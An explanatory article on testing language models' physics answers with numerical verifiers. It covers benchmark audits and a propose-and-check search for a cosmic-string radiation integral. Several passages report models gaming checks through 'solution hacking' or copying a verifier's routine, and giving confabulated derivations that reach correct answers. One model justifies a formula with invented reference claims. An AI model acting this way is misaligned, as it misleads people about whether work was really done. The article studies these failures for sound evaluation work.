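# Checking language models' physics and engineering answers with external numerical verifiers

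## What are confabulated answers and external verifiers?

An external numerical verifier is software that tests a language model's answer to a scientific or engineering question by calculation or simulation. The language model, called the proposer, writes a formula, program or design, called a candidate. Separate code then computes the numbers and accepts or rejects the candidate. Researchers separate these roles because a language model writes wrong derivations in the same confident textbook prose as right ones, so the prose gives a reader very little evidence of whether a derivation is correct.

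A confabulated answer is a fluent, confident answer that no valid calculation or derivation supports. The word comes from medicine, where it describes the false stories that some patients with brain damage tell to fill gaps in memory, without intending to deceive. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's guidance, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), applies it to false content that an AI system presents confidently, including the invented logic or citations a model may give to support its answer.

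Some researchers use a narrower definition. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) reserve the word for a confident error that persists through every rewording of the question they try. If any rewording produces the right answer, they call the error a semantic illusion. They also exclude answers that express doubt, which seems right for any purpose, because "I don't know" misleads nobody. The rewording test matters less for verifiers, since a verifier receives only one candidate answer and cannot determine how the model would have answered a reworded question.

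### Four faults in one integral

Suppose someone asks a model to derive the exact value of

$$\int_0^{\pi} \sin^2 x \, dx .$$

The usual method is to rewrite $\sin^2 x$ as $(1-\cos 2x)/2$, which integrates to $x/2 - \sin(2x)/4$. Evaluating this at the limits gives $\pi/2$, or about 1.5708. A model can make an error here in four ways, and comparing its answer with 1.5708 catches only some of them.

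| Fault | What the model writes | Does it match 1.5708? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong result | $\sin^2 x$ integrates to $\sin^3 x/3$, which is zero at both limits, so the answer is 0 | No |
| Right result, invalid derivation | $\sin^2 x$ runs between 0 and 1, so its average is one half, and half of $\pi$ is $\pi/2$ | Yes |
| Unsound shortcut | A numerical routine gives 1.5708, which looks like $\pi/2$, so the exact value is $\pi/2$ | Yes |
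| Correct answer to a different question | The integral from 0 to $2\pi$ is $\pi$ | No, provided the verifier uses the original limits |

The averaging argument gives the correct value, $\pi/2$, but its reasoning is wrong because the midpoint of a function's range is not in general its average. For $\sin^4 x$, which also runs between 0 and 1, the same argument gives $\pi/2$ again, when the true value is $3\pi/8$. The mistake in the reasoning can't be detected from the answer $\pi/2$ alone.

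*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) reports similar real cases among 237 numbered solutions that three leading models wrote to hard physics questions. Two solutions reached the correct answer with no valid argument for it. One question asked, among other things, whether a resonance frequency in a model of a violin goes up or down when the player fits a mute. The solution argued that an amplitude falls, but "down" was correct because the added mass happens to lower the resonance frequency too. The other question asked how many eigenvalues of a certain system lie below 14. The solution treated two of them as identical when they are about 11.79 and 11.85, but the count was right because both are below 14. Another 22 solutions with correct answers contained a false step that didn't undermine the conclusion.

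Whether an invalid derivation matters depends on what the question requires. *PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark built from theoretical physics research, does not give full credit for a correct final formula alone when the question also requires a derivation, but it accepts any valid derivation. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026) grades the derivation and the final answer separately. One of its grading prompts instructs the judge to decide whether the final answer follows from the working shown and to ignore whether that answer is correct.

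An unsound shortcut passes the test without doing the work the question asked for. Unlike an invalid derivation, it may contain only true statements. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) calls this practice solution hacking and classifies a technique by the role it plays. Computing 1.5708 to check a $\pi/2$ already derived is good practice, but computing it first and matching it to a familiar constant replaces the derivation. In the paper's physics example, the model was supposed to use the law of elasticity to derive the shape of an elastic rope with zero natural length hanging under gravity. The model got stuck, correctly recalled that the shape is a parabola, and added a two-line justification afterwards.

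Physicists recall results too, so Ren and colleagues let a solution cite an established theorem as an input, provided it isn't the result the solver was asked to derive. The label therefore depends on the purpose of the question. For example, recalling the shape of the rope does no harm if an engineer only needs the shape. Some of the study's expert annotators marked cases as borderline.

A model can also give the correct answer to a different question. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) describes a problem that asks for the sum of three symmetry factors of Feynman diagrams. In all four attempts the model found the correct factors, 48, 16 and 128, but reported the sum of their reciprocals instead of 192. Comparison with a stored answer exposes this error. The error is more dangerous when the model also supplies the verifier's version of the problem. If the model submits the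 answer $\pi$ together with the limits 0 and $2\pi$, the software will confirm that the arithmetic is correct, even though it is for the wrong integral.

### What a numerical verifier takes in and returns

A numerical verifier takes a candidate answer in a form that a computer can run, the conditions of the problem (limits, boundary conditions, fixed quantities) and a tolerance for error. It returns computed values and a verdict. A favourable verdict is a certificate, a statement that the candidate satisfies the problem's conditions.

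Vyas and Stoev (2026), in *Structural Certification for Reliable Physical Design with Language Models*, describe a system of this kind for five areas of science and engineering, one of them electrical filters. Suppose the goal is a filter with a cutoff frequency of 1,000 hertz, and the model proposes a resistor of 1,000 ohms with a capacitor of 100 nanofarads. The cutoff of such a filter is

$$f_c = \frac{1}{2\pi RC},$$

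which comes to about 1,592 hertz. The check fails, and the software reports which condition the design broke, the value the goal required and the value the design produced. The model can then raise the resistance to about 1,592 ohms and try again. Their system has three possible outcomes: certified, impossible (when really different attempts all fail for the same physical reason) and unknown (when the goal lies outside what the software can calculate).

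The simplest sort of numerical verifier evaluates a formula directly by putting numbers into it, as in the filter check. For the integral, this means computing $\sin^2 x$ at many points between 0 and $\pi$ and adding up the areas of the strips under the curve.

A differential-equation solver handles problems that specify how a quantity changes from point to point, such as heat spreading through a plate. It divides space or time into small steps and either works forward through them or solves for all of them together. It can also compute the integral by finding a function $F$ with $F(0)=0$ and slope $\sin^2 x$, then evaluating $F(\pi)$. Alternatively, a verifier can substitute a candidate function into the equation and measure the residual, the amount by which the equation fails to balance. The wrong antiderivative $\sin^3 x/3$ has slope $\sin^2 x \cos x$, which is 0 at $x=\pi/2$ where it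 should be 1, so the residual there is −1. The correct antiderivative has a residual of zero everywhere.

An engineering simulator combines solvers like this with geometry, material data and component models. Given a whole design, it computes the quantities an engineer wants, such as a peak temperature or the timing of a signal on a chip. It can handle much more complex problems than a formula can, but it also relies on many more assumptions, any of which can be wrong.

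With a stored reference value, the software calculates nothing at test time and only compares the candidate answer with one that somebody worked out earlier. This is fast, but it works only for questions that somebody has already answered correctly. Yeadon and colleagues examined 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used test of expert-written problems, and judged 16 of the reference answers to be wrong or physically defective.

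### False acceptance and false rejection

A verifier can itself be wrong, either by passing a wrong candidate answer (a false acceptance) or by failing a correct one (a false rejection).

The tolerance alone can make a verifier accept a wrong answer or reject a right one. Ren and colleagues counted numerical answers as correct when they fell within 5% of the reference, a reasonable allowance for rounding. For the integral, whose exact value is $\pi/2$, that tolerance would accept 3/2, which is 4.5% too low. Requiring agreement to ten digits would exclude 3/2, but it would also exclude 1.5708, which is the correct answer rounded to four decimal places. A verifier can also reject a sound answer that follows a different convention from the reference. Yeadon and colleagues discarded a question on metal fatigue whose reference answer assumed ten million load cycles. One million is an equally standard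 choice, and a model that used it would have been marked wrong even if its physics was correct.

A verifier that rejects every answer never makes a false acceptance, but it is useless. One of the language models that Yeadon and colleagues tested as an error-detector came close to this, flagging 97% of the flawed solutions but also 92% of the sound ones. A claim that a check "catches 97% of errors" therefore means little without the rate at which it flags sound solutions.

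False rejections and false acceptances rarely do equal harm. After a false rejection, the proposer can usually try again, but a false acceptance passes on a wrong design as certified. Vyas and Stoev accept some false rejections for this reason, and their system did wrongly declare one achievable goal impossible. When the verifier only filters rough ideas that people will examine anyway, it could be reasonable to risk more false acceptances to avoid false rejections.

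### Verification and validation

Engineers had these worries about simulation long before language models. They distinguish verification, which checks whether the software solves its equations correctly, from validation, which checks whether those equations are the right ones for the real system.

*Introduction to VVUQ* (2025), teaching material from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), further divides verification into code verification and solution verification. In code verification, engineers run the program on a problem with a known solution and check how the error shrinks as they refine the grid. In solution verification, they estimate the numerical error in the output they care about, whose exact value is unknown. That error comes from rounding, stopping an iteration early, dividing continuous space into cells, and random sampling. ASME describes validation as a comparison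 with real-world observations, which must suit the intended use. For example, a traffic model for rush hour needs rush-hour data.

A solver can solve equations correctly even when they describe the physical system poorly. For example, the textbook equation for a pendulum replaces $\sin\theta$ with $\theta$, which is accurate for small swings, and gives a period that does not depend on how far the pendulum swings. A solver can compute that period to ten digits, but even an ideal pendulum takes about 18% longer when released from 90 degrees. The gap between the equations and the physical system is called model-form error, and more numerical precision does not reduce it.

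Lu, Jin and colleagues (2026) observe in *Can Theoretical Physics Research Benefit from Language Agents?* that models may use standard textbook approximations without checking whether they apply. If the proposer and the verifier both use the small-angle equation, their answers will agree exactly and both will be wrong by 18%. Vyas and Stoev acknowledge that a certificate from their software covers only the software's equations. A drug formulation that satisfies the standard theory of forces between suspended particles may still fail in a laboratory if forces outside that theory matter.

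The term "verification" can mislead because AI researchers use it for almost any check on a model's output. A candidate answer that passes an external numerical verifier has not been validated in the engineering sense unless the process used measurements at some point.

### Checks that do not work by numbers

A symbolic algebra system manipulates expressions by exact rules. It can differentiate $x/2 - \sin(2x)/4$ and show that the result equals $\sin^2 x$ for every $x$, whereas a numerical check covers only the points it samples. It can also fail to simplify two equal expressions to the same form, or apply a rule where it doesn't hold, such as replacing $\sqrt{x^2}$ with $x$ when $x$ is negative.

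A formal proof checker, such as Lean, goes further and tests every logical step of a proof written in a special language. If it accepts the proof, the formal statement is proved. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, put proof checkers at the top of an eight-step ladder of checks, ordered by how sound each check is and how hard it is to game. They note that the checker cannot verify that the formal statement matches the original question. A correct proof about the integral from 0 to $2\pi$ would pass even if the question was about a different integral. Tests that run a candidate against known data come second on the ladder, and simulators share the third step with physical experiments. This seems to rank simulators too high, since only an experiment can reveal that the equations are wrong.

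A language model's own judgment, including that of a second model acting as judge, ranks lowest among these checks. Its great advantage is that it can read an ordinary written derivation, which a numerical verifier cannot. Some judges do this fairly well. Without a reference answer, the best of the eight that Yeadon and colleagues tested flagged 73% of the flawed solutions and cleared 96% of the sound ones. But judges are also strongly influenced by what they are told about the answer, whereas an integration routine returns the same value regardless. The researchers gave seven judges solutions with wrong answers and told them that the wrong answer was certified correct. The share they flagged was 66 percentage points lower than when they were given the true answer, and 39 points lower than when they were given no answer.

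Asking a model to review its own work is weaker still, because a model that has wrongly learned that $\sin^2 x$ integrates to $\sin^3 x/3$ is liable to apply the same rule when it checks, and get 0 both times. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, measured a similar effect in six fairly small models answering questions about medical images. When a model that had made an error solved the problem afresh, without seeing its earlier answer, it produced the same or a compatible error 79% of the time. Missing knowledge is only part of the explanation, since *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports that models often correct a mistake presented as someone else's but miss the identical mistake in their own output. Training can help models catch such mistakes. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), even small models judged their own solutions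 much more accurately after practice at checking.

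## How often are current models wrong without a check?

On physics questions with one definite answer, the best models of late 2026 have error rates from almost zero to about 20%, depending on the questions. Published error rates are often much higher, largely because many reference answers and automatic graders are faulty. Weaker models get half or more of the harder questions wrong, and even the best models are less reliable on long tasks.

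### Fifty unpublished problems

A model may do well on published problems because it has seen the answers. To avoid this, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) built *TheoPhysEval* from problems in current research, asking specialists across theoretical physics for ones whose answers are easy to check, hard to guess and not available anywhere. Some contributors used unpublished calculations from their notes. More often, they took a problem from one of their recent papers and changed the conditions so that the old answer gave no clue to the new one.

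One problem adapts a published calculation about black holes from five dimensions to four. The solver has to derive the new equations and integrate them numerically, because they have no exact solution. This took one of the original paper's authors about a day. The set contains no major open problems, because the researchers advised contributors to publish those directly. The researchers kept problems that AI could already solve, since they wanted a fair sample of research calculations.

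They also made the grading numerical by adding specific values to questions whose natural answer was a formula and asking for the resulting number. Five agents, each a language model that could run code, then attempted all 50 problems once with web search and once without.

| Model | Solved with web search | Solved without web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
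| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

GPT-6-Astra's 49 solutions cost an average of about $2.30 per problem. These agents had no external check, but they could run code to test their own work, so the scores don't measure how models perform without any check.

The problem that Astra missed was to find a differential equation that produces a given curve. The intended equation contains a time delay and derivatives of fractional order, which goes beyond the usual meaning of "differential equation", so I would not count this as much of a failure. However, 50 problems is a small sample, and one failure in 50 is statistically compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 11%.

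At first Astra seemed to have failed several more problems. When the researchers went back to the experts who had contributed them, they found subtle mistakes in the experts' solutions. After the experts corrected these mistakes, Astra's answers were right in all of these cases.

Comparing answers this way misses an expert's mistake when the model makes the same one, because the answers match and nobody has a reason to look again. Some contributors had used AI tools to help solve their problems, so shared mistakes are possible, though they are probably rare when the answer is a number that is hard to reach by chance.

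### Wrong reference answers

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, a Yale-led study, found faulty references on a much larger scale. Three of the six benchmarks it covers draw on existing exercises: UGPhysics (undergraduate), PHYBench (up to Olympiad level) and PRISM-Physics (more advanced). The other three use original questions written by experts: the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, CMT-Benchmark (condensed matter theory) and CritPt (research-level physics).

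OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol attempted 502 questions from four of the benchmarks, and the original graders rejected its answers to 250 of them. Physics doctoral students then examined every rejection, deciding whether the question made sense and whether the reference answer and the model's answer were right. Two students independently reviewed most cases. They disagreed on 29% of those, which a third student settled.

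Of the 250 cases, 143 had a defective question or reference answer. In another 95, the grader had rejected a correct answer to a sound question. Only 12 were errors by the model. For CritPt and CMT-Benchmark, specialists reviewed questions whether or not the model had failed them, and found seven more model errors.

The figure of 12 in 250, or about 5%, is the share of *rejections* that were the model's fault, not its error rate. It also leaves out some wrong answers. When a question was defective, the reviewers recorded only that, even if the model's physics was wrong too. On PHYBench and Humanity's Last Exam, the students saw only questions that the model had failed five times in a row, so they never saw the ones it got wrong only some of the time. The scores after correction are a better guide to how often the model is wrong.

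| Benchmark | Questions before and after the audit | GPT-5.6-Sol's score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100, 87 | 26.5% | 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 100, 74 | 13.0% | 94.6% |
| UGPhysics | 100, 82 | 83.0% | 92.1% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (physics) | 202, 116 | 47.3% | 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50, 49 | 61.0% | 87.2% |
| CritPt | 70, 54 | 32.3% | 87.5% |

These are averages over repeated attempts, so the model gets 5% to 21% of single attempts wrong. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 does slightly worse, with corrected scores between 76% and 88%.

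The corrected scores may be somewhat too high on the first four benchmarks, because the researchers removed defective questions only from among those the model had failed. If the model's answer matched a wrong reference answer, the question stayed in and counted as a success. CritPt and CMT-Benchmark don't have this problem. On CritPt, the model scored 83% on the questions as originally worded, once specialists graded it against their own solutions.

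The audit's examples show how a faulty reference answer makes a verifier mark correct work as wrong. One PHYBench question asks for the smallest possible speed of a flowing medium, but the reference formula simplifies to zero for any inputs. A PRISM-Physics question asks for an electron's time of flight without giving any distance or speed. GPT-5.6-Sol correctly replied that the information was insufficient, but the reference answer was 33 nanoseconds.

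Errors in reference answers matter more as models improve. Suppose that 16 of 100 reference answers are wrong, about the rate that Yeadon and colleagues found in Humanity's Last Exam, and that no wrong answer matches a wrong reference. If a model answers 60 questions correctly, the verifier rejects its 40 wrong answers and about 10 of its correct ones, so one rejection in five is false. If a model answers 95 correctly, the verifier rejects its 5 wrong answers and about 15 correct ones, so three rejections in four are false and the model's measured score is 80%.

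A wrong reference can do further harm if the model can retry. After the verifier rejects a correct answer, the model may keep changing it until it reaches the wrong value, which the verifier then accepts.

Graders sometimes reject correct answers even when the reference answer is right. PHYBench's grader compares the form of two expressions, and it gave no credit for a rope tension of $P/(3\sqrt{6})$ because the reference was $\sqrt{6}P/18$, although the two are equal (about $0.136P$). Comparing numerical values, as Chandra and colleagues did, removes this kind of error.

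Comparing formulas numerically doesn't settle questions of convention. In one problem about a polymer, the model's formula had a minus sign to show that the force was attractive, while the reference gave only the size of the force. Putting numbers into both formulas would give results with opposite signs. Chandra and colleagues discovered after their final runs that two of their questions had left a convention open, and they had to accept more than one answer.

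### Which mistakes remain

Quantum field theory, the mathematical framework of particle physics, involves long derivations in which one lost sign or factor changes the result. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* reports how 39 models scored on 75 problems in this field, from hard graduate level to early research level. Scores ranged from 41.3%, for two of Meta's older Llama models, to 100%, for OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol. Twelve models scored above 95%.

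GPT-6.1-Sol, the best model, got a perfect score only because its answers had a second check. Symbolic algebra software confirmed 68% of them, and a language model judge accepted the rest after comparing them with the reference solutions. Human experts agreed with this judge about correctness in 98% of a sample of 60 responses, so the final scores are probably close to right.

Among the weaker half of the models, 47% of failures were conceptual, meaning that the model used the wrong physics or method. Among the stronger half, 23% were. The stronger models' most common failure, at 32%, was not giving the requested answer in the requested form. For instance, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly found both lowest-energy states of a theory but lost the point because it didn't put them in a box. Such a mistake would matter little to a physicist reading the answer, but it would stop an automated pipeline.

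A more serious error is replacing the result a problem calls for with a more familiar one, which accounted for another 23% of the stronger models' failures. In one problem, Kimi K3, a model from Moonshot AI, correctly derived the conserved charge but then multiplied it by the coupling constant $e$ to match the usual textbook definition, even though the problem had specified a different definition.

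Models made similar mistakes in the other two studies. On one of the 50 unpublished problems, Opus 5.5 used starting conditions from a related paper instead of those in the question. Gemini and GLM applied the published five-dimensional formulas to the four-dimensional black hole problem. In the Yale study, GPT-5.6-Sol took a minus sign from a paper that calculates a slightly different quantity in three of its four attempts at one question.

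On the quantum field theory problems, 7.2% of correct answers on average also came with derivations that did not support them. The rate was roughly 20% to 40% for the Llama models and close to zero for several of the strongest models.

In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 derived the central charge of a theory, a number that characterises its symmetry. Its expression implies a value of 2 for every value of the theory's parameter $\lambda$. It then mentioned "careful sign tracking (which many references confirm)" and stated the correct formula, $-12\lambda^2+12\lambda-2$. The formula would pass a numerical check even though the derivation is confabulated. The percentages here are rough, because experts agreed with the judge about such cases only 73% of the time.

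### Long tasks

A small error rate per step becomes a large one over a long task. *PHYRD* tests models on deriving published results in several parts. The best model answered 88% of the parts correctly but got every part right in only 68% of the problems. If errors were independent, a model that gets 88% of parts right would complete a four-part problem about 61% of the time, so the drop is about as expected. Across five models, 78 of the 133 incomplete solutions missed just one part.

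Software helps with some of these errors. The researchers compared the same models with and without tools for symbolic calculation and literature search on a second set of problems, which change the conditions of a published result. With the tools, calculation errors, such as wrong coefficients, fell from 123 to 67, while conceptual errors, such as missing arguments, stayed at a similar level.

Tasks that depend on simulation seem harder, though the evidence is mixed. Four of the 50 unpublished problems require simulating classical systems, such as air flowing over a plate or particles moving around a pair of vortices. The five agents together passed 12 of 20 attempts at these with web search and 8 of 20 without. On the 45 problems outside classical physics, they passed about three quarters of attempts with or without search. Without web search, Astra failed two of the four simulation problems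 and only one of those 45.

Four problems are too few to support a conclusion, and the results on another four linked problems in the same set suggest the opposite. These require an agent to write a program that calculates the structure of atoms, then build on its results to model the electrons in magnesium diboride, a superconductor. Astra and Opus 5.5 solved all of them, with and without web search. GLM solved all four without web search but failed all four with it, because an early sign error carried through the rest of the work.

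Reproducing a whole published study is even harder. *AI Is Bad at Physics*, an essay about the paper-reproduction benchmark PRBench, reports that models consistently made small errors in data analysis and simulation that led to wrong final results.

Open research problems are at the far end of this scale. The Yale researchers tried several in theoretical physics, using the kind of agents that had succeeded on open conjectures in mathematics, and did not fully solve any. Such problems have no reference answers yet, so nobody can measure an error rate by comparing a model's answers with them.

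## How does a propose-and-check search work?

In a propose-and-check search, a language model writes many candidates, a verifier scores each one, and the scores determine which candidate the model rewrites next. The method suits problems where nobody has derived the answer but a computer can calculate its numerical value one case at a time. The verifier can then compute its own reference values without needing an expert's solution.

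Michael Brenner, Vincent Cohen-Addad and David Woodruff ran such a search to find a formula for the gravitational waves that cosmic strings would emit. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (Woodruff, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, 2026) first described the search in February, and the three researchers published a fuller account in March. The proposer was Gemini Deep Think, a Google model built for long reasoning. The researchers don't claim that the problem is deeply significant for physics, but they describe the search in unusual detail, including its prompts and an error that its score did not expose.

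### The integral

Cosmic strings are hypothetical thin threads of energy that may have formed in the early universe. A closed loop of string would oscillate and emit gravitational waves at a series of frequencies, or harmonics, numbered $N = 1, 2, 3$ and so on. For one simple family of loops, the power in harmonic $N$ is a constant divided by $N^2$, multiplied by the integral

$$I(N,\alpha)=\int_{S^2} f_N(e_1)\,f_N(e_2)\,d\Omega, \qquad f_N(t)=\frac{1-(-1)^N\cos(N\pi t)}{1-t^2}.$$

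The integral covers every direction in which a wave can leave the loop. Two fixed unit vectors describe the loop's motion. The cosines of the angles between these vectors and the wave's direction are $e_1$ and $e_2$. The angle between the two vectors is $\alpha$, which is 90 degrees for a square loop.

The denominator of $f_N$ is zero at $t = \pm 1$. For whole numbers $N$ the numerator is zero there too, so the function stays finite, but a program that evaluates it at those points gets zero divided by zero. Near those points the function has tall, narrow spikes. At $N = 20$ the spikes reach about 23, while near the middle the function swings between 0 and about 2, and it goes through 20 full oscillations between $t=-1$ and $t=1$. The integral multiplies the function by a second copy tilted by $\alpha$. A numerical routine needs a very fine grid to resolve these spikes and oscillations, and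 the grid must get finer as $N$ grows.

Storm and Scherrer (2024), in *Gravitational Radiation Power Spectrum of Garfinkle-Vachaspati Cosmic String Loops*, computed the integral numerically for a range of angles. Physicists had expected the power to fall as $1/N^2$, but they found that it falls more slowly, as $(\ln N)/N^2$. They could prove this only for square loops and even $N$, where for large $N$

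$$I \approx 4\pi\,[\gamma + \ln(N\pi)],$$

with $\gamma \approx 0.577$ (Euler's constant). That partial proof took Robert Scherrer about six months.

Scherrer then asked GPT-5 Pro, an OpenAI model, for the odd values of $N$, and described the attempt in a section of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025). The first run showed no progress for several hours, so Scherrer stopped it. On the second, with a pointer to the earlier paper, the model reasoned for 40 minutes and derived the same large-$N$ formula by a different method. It also added a correction for smaller $N$:

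$$I \approx 4\pi\,[\gamma + \ln(N\pi) - \mathrm{Ci}(N\pi)],$$

where Ci is a standard function called the cosine integral.

GPT-5 Pro supplied a table comparing the large-$N$ result with numerical integration. The two agreed closely at large $N$ but not below about $N=5$. Even the corrected formula is inaccurate at $N=1$, where it gives about 20.7 and the integral is about 16.2. The result also covered only square loops, and Brenner, Cohen-Addad and Woodruff wanted a formula for every $N$ and every angle.

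### One round of the search

Each candidate in the search consisted of a mathematical expression written in LaTeX (the standard typesetting language for formulas) and a Python function that calculated its value. One round went as follows.

1. The system picks an earlier candidate and shows it to the model with its score.
2. The model writes a new expression and a function that takes $N$ and $\alpha$ and returns a single number.
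3. The verifier runs the function at randomly chosen values of $N$ and $\alpha$, and compares the results with a high-precision numerical integral.
4. The score is the error, $|I - I_{\text{numerical}}|$, so lower is better. The new candidate joins the collection with that score.

If the code crashed or the numbers diverged, the system returned Python's error message to the model, showing which line had failed. A wrong formula that runs without errors produces a bad score but no error message, so the model has to find the mistake by rereading its derivation.

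The search generated about 600 candidates, and the numerical feedback eliminated more than 80% of them early, leaving fewer than 120 that needed serious attention. Checking all 600 derivations by hand would have taken a person far longer, and the time saved is probably the greatest practical benefit of the design.

### Choosing which candidate to develop

The simplest policy is to always rewrite the best candidate so far, but if its approach stops yielding improvements, the search will keep producing small variations on it. Choosing candidates at random avoids this but puts most of the effort into bad ones.

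The researchers adapted a compromise from Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025), in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*. That system is called ERA, and its selection rule is called PUCT (short for "predictor plus upper confidence bound applied to trees"). The candidates form a tree, in which each new one is the child of the candidate it was rewritten from. The rule selects the candidate $u$ with the highest value of

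$$\text{RankScore}(u) \;+\; c\cdot\frac{1}{|T|}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{V_{\text{total}}}}{1+V(u)}.$$

The first term rewards good scores. It is the candidate's rank among all candidates so far, rescaled to run from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The second term rewards candidates with few descendants. Here $|T|$ is the number of candidates, $V(u)$ is one plus the number of descendants of $u$, and $V_{\text{total}}$ is the sum of $V(u)$ over all candidates. The constant $c$ sets the balance between the two terms, and Aygün and colleagues found that $c=1$ worked well.

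For example, suppose the model has written a first attempt and three rewrites of it. It has then rewritten the best of these, B, three more times without improving on it. That makes seven candidates. The first attempt has a count of 7, B has a count of 4 and the other five have a count of 1 each, for a total of 16. B's value is

$$1 + \frac{1}{7}\cdot\frac{4}{1+4} \approx 1.114.$$

If the second-best candidate has no descendants yet, its value is

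$$\frac{5}{6} + \frac{1}{7}\cdot\frac{4}{1+1} \approx 1.119.$$

The search therefore leaves B for now and works on the second-best candidate. B still led by about 1.15 to 1.10 before the third failed rewrite.

The rule uses ranks instead of raw scores, so it doesn't depend on the units of the score. This is useful for an integral, where one candidate may be wrong by 10 and another by a billionth. The rule also applies to every candidate in the tree at each step, so the search can return to an idea it left hundreds of rounds earlier.

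Very little of this is specific to cosmic strings. The public reference code, Google Research's *ERA*, requires only two functions from the user, one that generates a new candidate from an old one and one that runs and scores it. Dorfman and Brenner (2026) report in *Empirical Research Assistance (ERA)* that Google researchers have also applied the search to the shape of solar panels. In Aygün and colleagues' tests, scores usually stopped improving after 300 to 1,000 candidates, so about 600 is an ordinary size for such a search.

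### Why the prompt had to ask for a formula

The model could score well without finding a formula by writing a few lines of Python that integrate $f_N(e_1)f_N(e_2)$ numerically. The verifier would find almost no error. This would be an unsound shortcut, because the researchers wanted a formula and already knew how to integrate numerically.

The shortcut could even score better than a correct answer, because the verifier measures the distance from $I_{\text{numerical}}$, which has a small error of its own. A program that copied the verifier's integration routine exactly would reproduce that error and score zero, while an exact formula would have a score equal to the size of the error.

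The researchers dealt with this by demanding an elegant closed-form solution in the prompt. In a later prompt, they also explicitly ruled out numerical integration. The numerical score did not measure whether the model followed these instructions.

An automatic test would be hard to write. Software could search the code for calls to a standard integration library, but the model could write its own integration loop instead. The distinction is also partly a matter of taste. The search found formulas that are infinite series of known functions. A program evaluates them by adding up many terms, which is also how it integrates numerically. Woodruff and colleagues call their result an exact closed form "with an infinite number of terms", though many mathematicians would not call an infinite series a closed form. The series is valuable because it shows how the integral depends on $N$ and $\alpha$,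 and a person has to read the formula to judge that.

### Six methods

Once the search had found a valid method, the researchers added a description of it to the prompt, told the model not to use it, and ran the search again. Without this instruction, nothing would have steered the search toward a second method, because the first already had an excellent score. They collected six methods by repeating this process.

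| Method | How it works | At large $N$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Generating function | Expands $f_N$ in powers of $t$, then gets the integrals over the sphere by differentiating an exponential | Loses precision |
| 2. Gaussian lifting | Uses the same powers, but gets the integrals from a Gaussian integral over all of space | Loses precision |
| 3. Hybrid | Uses the same powers, then converts them to Legendre polynomials | Loses precision |
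| 4. Galerkin matrix | Finds the Legendre coefficients by solving a set of linear equations | Stable |
| 5. Volterra recurrence | Calculates each Legendre coefficient from the earlier ones | Stable |
| 6. Gegenbauer expansion | Finds exact coefficients in another family of polynomials, then converts them to Legendre coefficients | Stable |

The two accounts differ on the order of events. In the February version, the model tried the power-series methods first, recognised that they were unstable and moved on to better ones by itself. In the March version, the model already had the Gegenbauer and Legendre solutions, and turned to power series because the researchers forbade them. The March version fits the published prompt, which describes the Gegenbauer method as the one to avoid. If it is correct, the model deserves less credit for judgment, since the researchers' restriction led it to the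 weaker methods.

Methods 4 to 6 rely on Legendre polynomials, a standard family written $P_0, P_1, P_2$ and so on, which is well suited to functions on a sphere. If

$$f_N(t)=\sum_j C_{2j}P_{2j}(t),$$

then a known theorem turns the whole integral into a single sum:

$$I(N,\alpha)=\sum_{j=0}^{\infty}w_j\,P_{2j}(\cos\alpha)\,C_{2j}^2,\qquad w_j=\frac{4\pi}{4j+1}.$$

The remaining problem is to find the coefficients $C_{2j}$. Calculating them directly means integrating $f_N$ against each polynomial, which brings back the awkward denominator $1-t^2$.

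Method 6 avoids this by expanding $f_N$ in Gegenbauer polynomials first. To extract one coefficient from such an expansion, one multiplies the function by the matching polynomial and by a weight, then integrates. For this family the weight is $1-t^2$, exactly the denominator of $f_N$. The two cancel:

$$\int_{-1}^{1}\frac{1-(-1)^N\cos(N\pi t)}{1-t^2}\;G_{2m}(t)\,(1-t^2)\,dt=\int_{-1}^{1}\left[1-(-1)^N\cos(N\pi t)\right]G_{2m}(t)\,dt,$$

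where $G_{2m}$ is the Gegenbauer polynomial. What is left is a cosine multiplied by a polynomial, and its integral is a standard expression in Bessel functions. Each Legendre coefficient is then $4j+1$ times a sum of Gegenbauer coefficients. Mathematicians have long known all of these ingredients, so the useful step was to notice that this family's weight matches this denominator.

### Why the power series lose precision

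Methods 1 to 3 are mathematically correct, but they give badly wrong results at large $N$ in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. Their coefficients are sums of terms with alternating signs and size $(N\pi)^{2j}/(2j)!$. At $N=20$ the largest term is about $10^{26}$, but the integral for a square loop is only about 59, so the terms must cancel almost completely.

Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, so rounding a number near $10^{26}$ can cause an error of around $10^{10}$, much larger than the answer. The error grows quickly with $N$ because the largest terms grow roughly as $e^{N\pi}$. In the researchers' comparison at $N=20$, Method 2 failed completely, while the stable methods matched the numerical integral to within the integral's noise.

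Extra digits solve the problem but slow the computation. One program the model wrote for a power-series method estimates how many digits the cancellation will destroy and adds a safety margin. It uses 63 digits at $N=20$ and would need about 1,400 at $N=1000$. According to a comment in the code, an earlier version used a larger estimate and ran more slowly, so the model had evidently been improving its own program.

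The verifier scores the program's output, so it may reject a correct formula if the code evaluates it inaccurately. This did little harm here, because the researchers wanted a formula they could use at large $N$. In a search for a proof or an exact identity, the same error could discard the right answer.

### What people did

The model wrote the 600 candidates and the verifier scored them without anyone intervening. The March account describes the AI system as solving the problem autonomously, which is true of this step. But people made several decisions that affected the result, including which problem to solve and which methods to forbid.

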